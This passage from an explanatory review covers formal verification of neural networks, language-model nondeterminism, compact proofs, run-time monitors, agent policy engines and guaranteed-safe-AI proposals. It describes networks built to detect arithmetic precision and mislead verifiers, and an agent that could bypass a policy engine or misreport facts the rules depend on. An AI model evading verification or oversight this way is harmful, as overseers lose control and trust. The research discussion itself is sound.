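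- In 4-byte arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0. In 8-byte arithmetic it is 1.

A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, sometimes in a different order on each run, so a network with fixed weights can have several possible outputs for the same input. Such a network is nondeterministic in the technical sense, so Szász and colleagues use a specification that requires every possible output for every input in the region to be acceptable.

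They also distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds for the exact network, even if the verifier itself uses rounded arithmetic. A practically sound one gives correct bounds for the network as it runs on a particular machine. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Running the verifier with perfect precision doesn't help, because it would still analyse the exact network rather than the one running on the machine.

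An attacker can exploit this difference. A few units could calculate a sum like those above, and later layers could use the result as a switch. In the exact network the sum is 1 and the network behaves well, but on a machine where the sum comes out as 0, the network gives the wrong answer for most inputs. A verifier that analyses the exact network would cover only the first case. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of operations in this way, and these misled every verifier they tested.

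For a network from a trusted source, the danger is smaller because rounding usually changes the scores only slightly. If a verifier proves that the correct label's score is at least 0.01 higher than any other, and engineers prove that rounding never changes that difference by more than 0.001, the correct label will also have the highest score on the real machine. The engineers have to prove the rounding bound for the machine and software in use.

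Rounding also affected results in the competition, where no attacker was involved. In 2025 the organizers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the main part twice. The tools had 62 incorrect or unsupported answers when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly. Allowing a tolerance of 0.000001 raised the total to 495, because more counterexamples counted as valid and contradicted other tools' claims of proof. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which bases its claims of proof on sampling and is unsound in this respect, according to its developer. For the other tools combined, the number rose from 7 to 58.

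In 2026 the organizers changed the rule so that a counterexample that misses violating the property by at most 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the reference program that checks counterexamples also rounds its results. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic as one way to make practical soundness possible. It stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point, and engineers can build the network so that its total rounding error stays within a known limit.

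## Language models: what has been proved about them

A language model is hard to verify because it usually picks its words at random, has billions of weights, and does work that nobody has specified formally. Each of these obstacles needs a different remedy, and randomness is the easiest to deal with, but researchers often treat them as one. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies, attributes the difficulty of verifying learned systems to their "non-deterministic and often unexplainable nature", and lists language models as a subject for future research.

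### How chance enters

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a score zᵢ for every token i that could come next. The software around the model turns these scores into probabilities, using a setting T called the temperature:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has probability 0.73 at T = 1. That probability falls to 0.62 at T = 2 and rises to 0.88 at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score.

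Mathematically, a language model is a Markov chain whose state is the text written so far. Its probabilities are better known than those of most Markov chains, because the network calculates them.

Random sampling limits which properties can be true of a language model. At any temperature above 0, the softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero. A model that samples from all tokens can therefore produce any text, so "the model never writes this string" is false whatever its weights are. Engineers can still prove that the string's probability is small, or change the software so that it never picks certain tokens.

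### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Language model services still give different answers to the same question at temperature 0, a setting that removes random sampling. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

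The differences start with the rounding errors described in the previous section, which depend on the order of the additions. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the common assumption that the order varies because the processor's parts work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times.

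The number of requests that the server handles together does vary. Servers process requests from several users in one batch to save time, and they add up numbers in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. If a request is alone, the processor splits its sum between two units, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each unit handles whole requests, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in the last digits. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that difference is enough to change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may change.

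The requests in a batch together determine the server's output. But a single user can't know what other people are asking, so for that user the service is nondeterministic in the technical sense.

### What repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a model of 8 billion parameters, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 60% longer.

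LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. This version also makes random sampling repeatable by deriving the random numbers from a seed the user supplies, so the same prompt and seed produce the same answer even above temperature 0.

The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer can slow its whole batch, reducing tokens per second by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on larger models. Their system keeps most of the fast routines but makes every batch look the same size. It reads each prompt separately and fills the batch with dummy entries when the model writes. This increased throughput by 15% to 324% compared with the earlier approach. The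 guarantee of repeatable answers applies only to one combination of hardware, software and number format.

### A proof that a model repeats itself

A system can pass a repeatability test and still not always repeat itself. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, examined the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, in two configurations each. They checked whether the scores for the next token stayed identical to the last bit when they varied how the server divided up the work. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched every time in three of the four configurations. In the fourth, they matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between scores calculated while reading a text and scores calculated while writing the same text. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every kind of test.

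Qin and colleagues then wrote a formal specification of repeatability. It covers any two runs with the same model, set-up, prompt and sampler state. If one run has produced fewer tokens than the other, its record of scores and tokens must match the beginning of the longer record exactly.

They built a new engine, Vosti, and proved that it meets this specification. The proof has two parts:

- The first part covers the program that schedules requests and stores intermediate results for reuse. Its main invariant is that every stored value equals the value that a fresh calculation would give. The team proved this with Verus, a solver-based tool.
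- The second part covers the routines that run on the graphics processor. An automatic analyser shows that each routine performs the same operations on a request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch.

Verifying the first part's 14,000 lines of code took about 65,000 lines of proof. The trusted base includes the graphics processor, the compiler for its routines, the analyser and the connection between the two parts. The proof also assumes that certain intermediate results never become infinite.

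Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, the largest of which has 31 billion parameters, but it was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. Model size doesn't limit the proof, because the proof treats each operation of the network as an unknown function and doesn't depend on the values of the weights. For the same reason, the proof doesn't restrict what the model writes. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine whose scores were always zero would satisfy their specification.

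Engineers can therefore make a model's output repeatable, and even prove that it is, without being able to verify its answers. Repeatability makes testing more useful because engineers can reproduce a bad answer and investigate it. But each test covers only one prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

### Questions about transformers that no algorithm can answer

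A proof about every prompt has to consider the network itself. Almost all language models are transformers, in which each layer uses a step called attention to let every position in a text draw on information from other positions. One kind of transformer, an encoder, reads a text and accepts or rejects it. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied how hard it is to determine whether a given encoder accepts at least one text.

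Many verification tasks contain this question. For example, an engineer may want to prove that an encoder accepts a file only if a permitted value follows every key. The proof fails exactly when the encoder accepts some file that breaks this rule.

The answer depends on how precisely the encoder calculates and how long the text can be:

| Arithmetic | Length of the text | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
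| Exact | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Any computable arithmetic | At most n tokens | NP-complete if n counts towards the size of the problem |
| Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Decidable, but can take exponential time even with lucky guesses |

The undecidability proof uses a puzzle with square tiles. The player gets a set of tiles, rules about which may be neighbours, and a first and a last tile. The player must build a staircase with any number of rows, placing one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether it has a solution.

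Sälzer and colleagues write a staircase as a text, row by row, and construct an encoder with only four layers that accepts exactly the correct solutions. The first two layers work out the row and column of each tile. The third compares each tile with its neighbours, and the fourth checks that no comparison has failed. An algorithm that could always tell whether an encoder accepts at least one text would therefore solve every tile puzzle, which no algorithm can do.

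Letting the precision grow slowly with the length of the text doesn't help, because the encoder can still store the row and column numbers exactly. But with a fixed number of bits, it can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so any sufficiently long text contains passages whose removal wouldn't change whether the encoder accepts it. If the encoder accepts any text, it therefore also accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, and an algorithm can search all texts up to that length.

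The corresponding complexity class is NEXPTIME, which contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Sälzer and colleagues place the fixed-precision problem in this class if the encoder represents positions in a repeating pattern, as many real models do. If the encoder can represent positions in any way, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and therefore provably harder than SAT.

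Limiting the text to n tokens has a similar effect. If the problem's size includes n itself, the problem is NP-complete, like SAT. If the size includes only the number of digits in n, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, since a seven-digit limit already allows texts of millions of tokens.

These results don't cover the decoders that most chatbots use to write text. Sälzer and colleagues excluded them because models that combine an encoder with a decoder are so expressive that almost all such questions about them are easily shown to be undecidable. The hardness proofs also use a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions. The researchers don't know whether these results hold for the usual form, which gives every position some weight.

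Undecidability does not rule out verifying a language model in use. Such a model has fixed-precision numbers and a maximum text length, so a checker could in principle try every text, though in practice there are too many. Proofs about a particular model also remain possible, as they do for ordinary programs.

### Short proofs about very small transformers

Checking every input is a proof, but a very long one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to write shorter proofs by first working out how a network does its task. Mechanistic interpretability means studying a network's weights to discover what algorithm it has learned.

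Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers answered correctly on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The researchers wanted to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. Each proof uses a program C that calculates b from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument that b can't exceed the true accuracy, whichever network C is applied to. The proof's length is roughly the number of calculations C performs.

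By studying the weights, they found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. When a number increases by one, the attention it receives rises by a factor of about 3.4. The table shows how different uses of this knowledge affected the result:

| How the proof works | Calculations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
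| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together and assume the worst about each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on how attention mixes information. The network answers correctly for four different numbers if it answers correctly for certain simpler inputs, each containing the largest number, the last number and at most one other.

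The two shortest proofs take about the same number of calculations, but one gives a bound twice as high. The cruder proof adds worst cases that can't occur together, as interval arithmetic does. The better one first separates the large, predictable part of a quantity from its small variations. Gross and colleagues also found that bounds were tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely, even when proofs were equally long.

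Much of the remaining loss comes from small irregularities that nobody can explain. In one attempt, the researchers simplified three matrices separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The bound on the total error was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proved accuracy useless. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice.

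### Attempts to extend compact proofs

Later research applied the method to networks that learn multiplication tables from abstract algebra. A more detailed explanation again gave a tighter bound for the same proof length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of neural networks, since a better explanation should lead to a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

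But people had to write a new proof strategy for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) investigates how to automate this for a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the activity in many of the model's layers as a combination of a few features. The researchers show how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes.

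The proof follows the error of this description from layer to layer. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing error, and δₗ is the new error that arises there, then:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

If each layer can double the error, ten layers can multiply it by 1,024. The researchers obtained meaningful bounds within individual parts of the network, but not for the full model. They also trained crosscoders in which one feature dominates each unit's activity. This reduces the new errors, but not enough to give a meaningful bound for the full model.

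The model has about 4,000 times as many parameters as the networks that find the largest number, but is tiny compared with current chatbots. If explanations of larger models also leave unexplained errors in every layer, more computing power alone won't make the bounds useful. Researchers would need better explanations, or a reason why the errors don't accumulate.

### Limits on the probability of a bad answer

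Engineers can also aim for a guarantee about probabilities, which they can calculate by running the model without analysing its weights. Suppose a model has to answer a certain question with exactly "yes" or "no". Its first token is "yes" with probability 0.6, "no" with 0.3, "maybe" with 0.06 and "y" with 0.04. It stops after "yes" with probability 0.95 and after "no" with probability 0.9. The possible answers then fall into three groups:

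- Acceptable answers have a total probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.84.
- Answers that start with "maybe", or continue after "yes" or "no", are unacceptable. Their total probability is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.12.
- The remaining 0.04 is undecided, because "y" could still become "yes".

The probability of an acceptable answer is therefore between 0.84 and 0.88. Three runs of the network establish this range, and a fourth, to see what follows "y", would narrow it. The bounds are exact for this prompt, apart from rounding, and the method works for a model of any size that engineers can run.

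Exploring a model's possible answers and adding up their probabilities works much less well for long answers. Even if the most likely token always has probability 0.9, the most likely answer of 100 tokens has a probability of only 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. A tool may therefore have to explore an enormous number of answers to reach a useful total. The service must also calculate the same probabilities as the tool, which is one reason to want an inference engine that gives repeatable results.

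Engineers can cover many prompts by defining a set and testing a random sample from it. For example, a template with 1,000 professions and 1,000 questions produces a million prompts. If engineers test 3,000 random prompts and find no bad answers, the 3/n rule lets them be 95% confident that the probability of a bad answer is below 0.1%. This method needs only the model's answers, so it works for a model of any size.

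However, this is an average over the set, so nearly 1,000 of the million prompts could still produce a bad answer every time. Like any sample, it also doesn't cover prompts outside the set, which attackers can write. A calculation for a single prompt and a sample from a set are both far weaker than a proof for every prompt.

### Which properties of text can be written down

All of these methods need a definition of a bad answer. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) argues that properties are harder to identify and formalize for models that generate content than for classifiers. One option is to adapt robustness by requiring similar prompts to produce similar answers, but someone must then define when two answers are similar.

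Some requirements are easy to state formally, though the formal version may leave out part of what people want:

| What people want | A statement that a program can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Readable data | The output follows the grammar of a data format | Whether the data are correct |
| No leaked password | The output doesn't contain the password | The password spelled backwards |
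| Safe use of tools | Every call uses a permitted tool and permitted settings | Whether the call is a good idea |
| Honesty | No accepted statement | |
| Harmlessness | No accepted statement | |

A definition of honesty would have to allow innocent mistakes and rule out misleading someone with statements that are all true. Telling a mistake from a lie would require knowing what the model represents as true, and there is no agreed way to determine this from its weights.

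Whether a text is harmless depends on who reads it and what they do next. A list of chemicals that people should never mix is safety advice for a cleaner and a recipe for someone who wants to make a poisonous gas. A specification of harmlessness would therefore need an environment model of readers and their behaviour.

Developers can replace such a requirement with one based on another network's score, for example that a classifier must rate every answer as harmless. The new requirement is precise, and engineers could try to bound the probability that a model violates it. But the classifier also learned its behaviour from examples, so a model could meet the requirement while giving harmful answers that the classifier doesn't recognize.

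An ordinary program can check each output of a language model against rules on grammar, forbidden strings and tool permissions before anyone uses it. That program is small enough to verify, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the model to enforce these rules.

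## Proving the parts around a learned component

Checking what a learned component does, instead of verifying the component itself, also works outside language models. Verified software might take over a car's brakes, block an AI agent's request or reject a faulty proof. But that software needs correct information, and sometimes only another learned component can supply it.

### A monitor that can take over the brakes

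Suppose a neural network drives a car along a straight road towards a stationary obstacle. Every τ seconds, a monitor written as ordinary code reads the speed v and the distance d to the obstacle. It either lets the network drive for another τ seconds or brakes until the car stops. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance.

If the brakes slow the car at a rate a, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a = 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. The monitor can't wait until exactly 40 metres remain, because the network might accelerate before the next check. If the car can gain speed at a rate of at most b, it travels at most vτ + bτ²/2 metres in that time and reaches a speed of at most v + bτ. The monitor therefore lets the network drive only if:

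d ≥ vτ + bτ²/2 + (v + bτ)²/(2a)

With τ = 0.1 seconds and b = 2 m/s², the right-hand side is 2 + 0.01 + 40.80, or about 42.8 metres.

The invariant is d ≥ v²/(2a), which means that the car can still stop in time. It leads to three proof obligations:

- At the start, the car is far enough away. This is an assumption about where the journey begins.
- If the network drives for τ seconds, at least (v + bτ)²/(2a) metres remain afterwards. The speed is at most v + bτ, so the car can still stop.
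- If the monitor brakes for t seconds, the car covers vt − at²/2 metres. The distance it needs to stop falls from v²/(2a) to (v − at)²/(2a), which is a reduction of exactly vt − at²/2. The safety margin therefore stays the same.

The only fact about the network that this proof uses is that it can't make the car accelerate faster than b. The proof would still hold if the network had a trillion weights or chose its actions at random.

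Shielding is a related technique for systems with many possible states and actions. Before the system runs, a tool analyses a model of the environment and finds the states from which some choice of actions can still prevent a violation. During operation, the shield replaces any action that could lead outside this set. If the model includes probabilities, the shield can instead block actions that raise the risk above a limit. State explosion limits how detailed the environment model can be, but the size of the network doesn't affect this analysis.

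The fallback also has to be safe. Stopping is usually safe for a car on an empty road, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash behind it.

### When the sensed distance is wrong

Suppose the sensor reports 43 metres when the obstacle is only 38 metres away. The monitor lets the network drive for another 0.1 seconds, during which the car covers 2 metres at constant speed. The sensor now reports 41 metres and the monitor brakes, but only 36 metres remain and the car needs 40. It hits the obstacle at:

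√(20² − 2 × 5 × 36) = √40 ≈ 6.3 metres per second, or 23 km/h

The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the distance was false. If engineers can show that the sensor never overestimates by more than 5 metres, the monitor can subtract 5 from every reading and the guarantee holds again. No such correction works if a camera system fails to detect a pedestrian. The assumed deceleration has to be right too. On ice, where braking might slow the car at only 1 m/s², it would need 200 metres to stop.

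Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, separate guards that rely on machine learning from guards that don't. A guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a fixed block of airspace needs only a conventional navigation system to locate the aircraft and a conventional guidance system to turn it back. Engineers can verify such a guard by established methods. A guard for a self-driving car, however, has to locate pedestrians, and usually depends on a learned perception system to do so.

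One compromise is an emergency brake with its own simple, conventional sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this leaves many hazards uncovered, since one study sorted 5.9 million accidents in the United States into 37 categories. The main driving system also has to avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would trigger the emergency brake. Sometimes it is easier to change the task, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, where it doesn't need to recognize pedestrians in traffic.

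Another option is to combine several kinds of sensor. Two components that each fail once in n uses will fail together once in n² uses if their failures are independent, a standard calculation given in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Two independent sensors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million. But if fog blinds both sensors on one occasion in 10,000, they will fail together at least a hundred times as often.

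When the guard receives correct data, it can greatly strengthen the case that the whole system is safe. Suppose the network proposes something dangerous on one occasion in 10,000, and engineers are 99% confident that the guard has no faults. An accident requires both a dangerous proposal and a faulty guard. If the two are independent, the probability of an accident on any occasion is at most 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million.

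### A policy engine for an agent's actions

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends emails or issues refunds. A policy engine can check each call before the tool runs. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) cites Cedar's verification in Lean as a sign that formal methods have become practical.

A shop might write two rules for its customer-service agent:

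- Permit: the agent may issue refunds of up to €100.
- Forbid: nobody may send a refund to an account less than a day old.

Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. The agent can therefore refund €80 to an old account but not to a new one. It can't refund €150, because no rule permits it. For the same reason, it can't delete a customer's records, even though nobody thought to forbid that.

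Amazon's developers wrote a mathematical model of the engine in Lean and proved, for example, that it refuses every request that no rule permits, that a single "forbid" overrides any number of "permits", and that the order of the rules makes no difference. Customers run a separate program written in Rust. The developers compare it with the Lean model on large numbers of randomly generated inputs, so the link between the proofs and the running program depends on testing.

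None of these proofs is about the agent. If the engine works and the shop uses the rules above, no single refund exceeds €100, but the agent could still send fifty refunds of €100 to one fraudster. The shop could add a limit on the daily total, but the engine would then need the correct total from another program, just as the braking monitor needs the correct distance. A rule such as "permit the refund if the customer has returned the goods" gives little protection if the agent reports whether the goods came back.

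The agent must also be unable to bypass the engine. If the agent has the password for the shop's bank account and can reach the bank's website, it can transfer money without calling the refund tool. Engineers have to isolate the agent from everything except the permitted tools, and they could use a verified kernel such as seL4 to do this.

### A proof checker for every answer

Proof checkers apply the same principle to answers. Suppose each attempt by a language model to prove some theorem has an independent 1% chance of producing a valid proof. After 500 attempts, the probability that it has found at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Randomness affects how long the search takes and whether it succeeds, but not whether a proof that passes the checker is valid.

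In September 2026 this method reached some of the best-known problems in mathematics. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from 9 September, reports which results had formal versions in Lean:

- OpenAI had fully formalized its results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The day before, it had announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about these equations.
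- The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related questions with Levent Alpöge, said that they had Lean-verified proofs of the three results they had made public.
- Anthropic had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem the week before. Mathematicians already had a proof of this theorem from the 1990s, so Lean confirmed a known result.

Buckmaster held back a fourth result, about solutions that become infinite in a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations, because its Lean verification had not finished.

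Miranda explains that people still have to check that a theorem is stated correctly in Lean. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes hundreds of pages, but the theorem itself is short: for n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A person can compare that sentence with its Lean version and let Lean check the proof.

The Navier–Stokes problem is harder to check in this way because its statement relies on many definitions. If someone defined a "smooth solution" so strictly that no function could qualify, a proof that some flow has no smooth solution would be trivial, and Lean would accept it. Readers of the blog post raised the same concern about misstated theorems and also discussed bugs in Lean. One reader had heard that these bugs appear only in examples designed to expose them, and another replied that a swarm of unsupervised AI agents might find such an example.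 A second, independently written checker would reduce that risk.

### Proposals to guarantee the safety of AI

Some researchers want to extend guards and proof checkers to everything a powerful AI system does. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes secure hardware that acts only when given a proof. A graphics processor would run a program only with a proof that it meets a specification, and a DNA synthesizer would produce a sequence only with a proof that it is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. AI systems would work out what a network has learned and rewrite it as code that a checker can verify.

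Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), and base their argument on Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every world that fits a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI system may find. This reasoning holds for a complete description of a finite machine. If the description leaves something open, a missing proof means only that some world matching the description violates the property, and the real world may be a different one. A system can therefore be safe without a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro make a better argument that, without a proof, people facing a capable adversary can't be confident of safety.

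Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. These parts resemble the three inputs that Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, and colleagues described for ordinary verification. The verifier may prove an upper limit on the probability of harm when it can't rule harm out completely.

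The authors also show how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least:

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.0001, this is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down safely unless it passes verification again. Someone still has to estimate ε, because it can't be derived from a proof about the model.

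### Dickson's objections

Dickson argued in 2024 that neither proposal could provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats in the near future. He objects mainly that proofs are about symbols, while AI systems act in the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing or about whether a transistor might fail. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk to a Mars mission.

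*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar, earlier objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that a proof about a real AGI would stay relevant once physicists revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is accurate enough for the conditions in which AI systems operate. They add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers testing, which also depends on such beliefs. But an explicit assumption can still be false, as the braking example shows, and a faulty sensor is much more likely to make it false than new physics is.

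Dickson also argued that nobody can model the most serious threats. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict what it does in a human body. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general point by arguing that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. However, a verifier has to be right about every action it allows, including actions whose effects nobody has studied, while an attacker needs to predict only the effects of the plan it chooses.

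### The case for narrower specifications

One defender of the proposals replied that Dickson had attacked a far more ambitious plan than the one in the papers. Dalrymple and colleagues do list narrow targets, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

A narrow rule, such as "never produce a sequence that contains any 50-letter stretch from this list of pathogens", can be stated without reference to biology. It is about strings of letters, so programmers can write it down exactly and prove that a program enforces it. The rule doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, or a customer who orders short pieces from several suppliers and joins them.

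The same paper also describes the broader idea that Dickson attacked, an AI agent that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise want biochemical design systems to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". The defender is therefore right about the narrow targets, but nobody knows how to achieve the broad ones, as Dickson says.

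Even narrow targets can be harder to specify than they look, because a specification can easily miss something important. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but Philipp's AI-written SSH program passed all its proofs while using the wrong keys.

A proof also has to describe the actual machine. Dickson noted that a buyer can't easily tell whether the DNA synthesizer on the bench matches the one in the proof, or whether a company's chatbot runs the program a checker approved. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that detects tampering, and sensors that come with proofs of their accuracy, but they list both as research problems.

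### Did AI help come too late?

Dickson's last main objection was that major help from AI with verification would come too late. He accepted that AI would probably make theorem proving easier, but saw much less evidence that it would help with modelling and specification. He predicted that AI would give major support for verification against serious threats only once it was well beyond the level of human experts, if ever. Tegmark and Omohundro had raised a similar worry, that turning a network's knowledge into verified code might itself require AGI.

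Within about two years, AI systems had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and could write many of the shorter proofs about real software. This is more than most people expected in 2024, but it doesn't contradict Dickson, who had himself distinguished proving from modelling. The new mathematics isn't evidence about modelling, because proving a theorem about an equation requires no measurements of the physical world.

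No comparable breakthrough has made models of human bodies or societies accurate enough for a proof of safety. Dickson's forecast has therefore held up so far for biological weapons and disinformation. It looks weaker for cyberattacks, another serious threat, because software is already a formal object and engineers can prove useful facts about it with a much simpler world model. AI agents have already written and verified security software, although most of those proofs only rule out certain programming errors.

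### How ARIA's programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It compared the guarantees it wanted with those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organization to develop the necessary machine learning.

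In late 2025 the agency abandoned that part of the plan before choosing a recipient, a decision that ARIA (2025) discusses in an interview. It put the money into general tools for modelling and verification instead. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then cancelled a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though existing projects could finish. The new focus is cybersecurity, and a funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

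In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons: AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The web page adds that this progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. None of these reasons is that modelling the physical world had proved impossible, but the agency now plans to demonstrate its tools first in the field where models are easiest to write.

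The programme runs until the end of 2027, and most of its results so far are preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. Neither the thesis nor the web page reports a finished AI system that operates in the physical world with a quantitative safety guarantee.

One method the programme is pursuing extends the idea behind the braking proof. The safety margin d − v²/(2a) is a simple certificate because the car is safe if the margin is never negative. For a power grid with a neural controller, such a formula may be too hard to work out by hand. Ammann describes training another network to act as the certificate and then checking that it has the required properties, which is much easier than finding one. This would prove only that the model of the grid is stable, so engineers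 would still have to show that the model matches the grid.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. Some of the funding therefore goes to tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

### What safety guidance accepts as evidence

Regulators and standards bodies usually want an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. For aircraft, the most serious failures must happen no more than roughly once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can test a new design for that long.

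Bloomfield and Rushby explain how engineers combine testing with an understanding of the design. If their analysis makes them 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours of testing without a failure support the conclusion that another 10n hours are likely to pass without one. To justify 100,000 hours of operation in an aircraft's first year, they would need 10,000 hours of testing. Experience from that year helps to justify the next. This argument depends on strong confidence before testing begins, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider such confidence infeasible for learned components because nobody understands in enough detail how they work. They call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

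They recommend run-time guards instead, and some industry guidance supports this. F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, endorses using verified conventional components to check a complex function while it runs and step in when necessary. Most of the evidence then concerns the monitor and the fallback, and engineers can accept much weaker evidence about the network. The University of York's guidance also accepts formal verification of the network itself.

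UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after release. Manufacturers define measurable warning signs, called safety performance indicators. For a car that should stay at least one metre from pedestrians, one indicator could be how often it comes closer. If one car does so unusually often, its sensors may be dirty or broken. If the whole fleet does, the design or the assurance case may be wrong. These measurements can reveal false assumptions behind a proof. They can also reveal errors in the sensed distance, but only if the car has an independent way to detect them.

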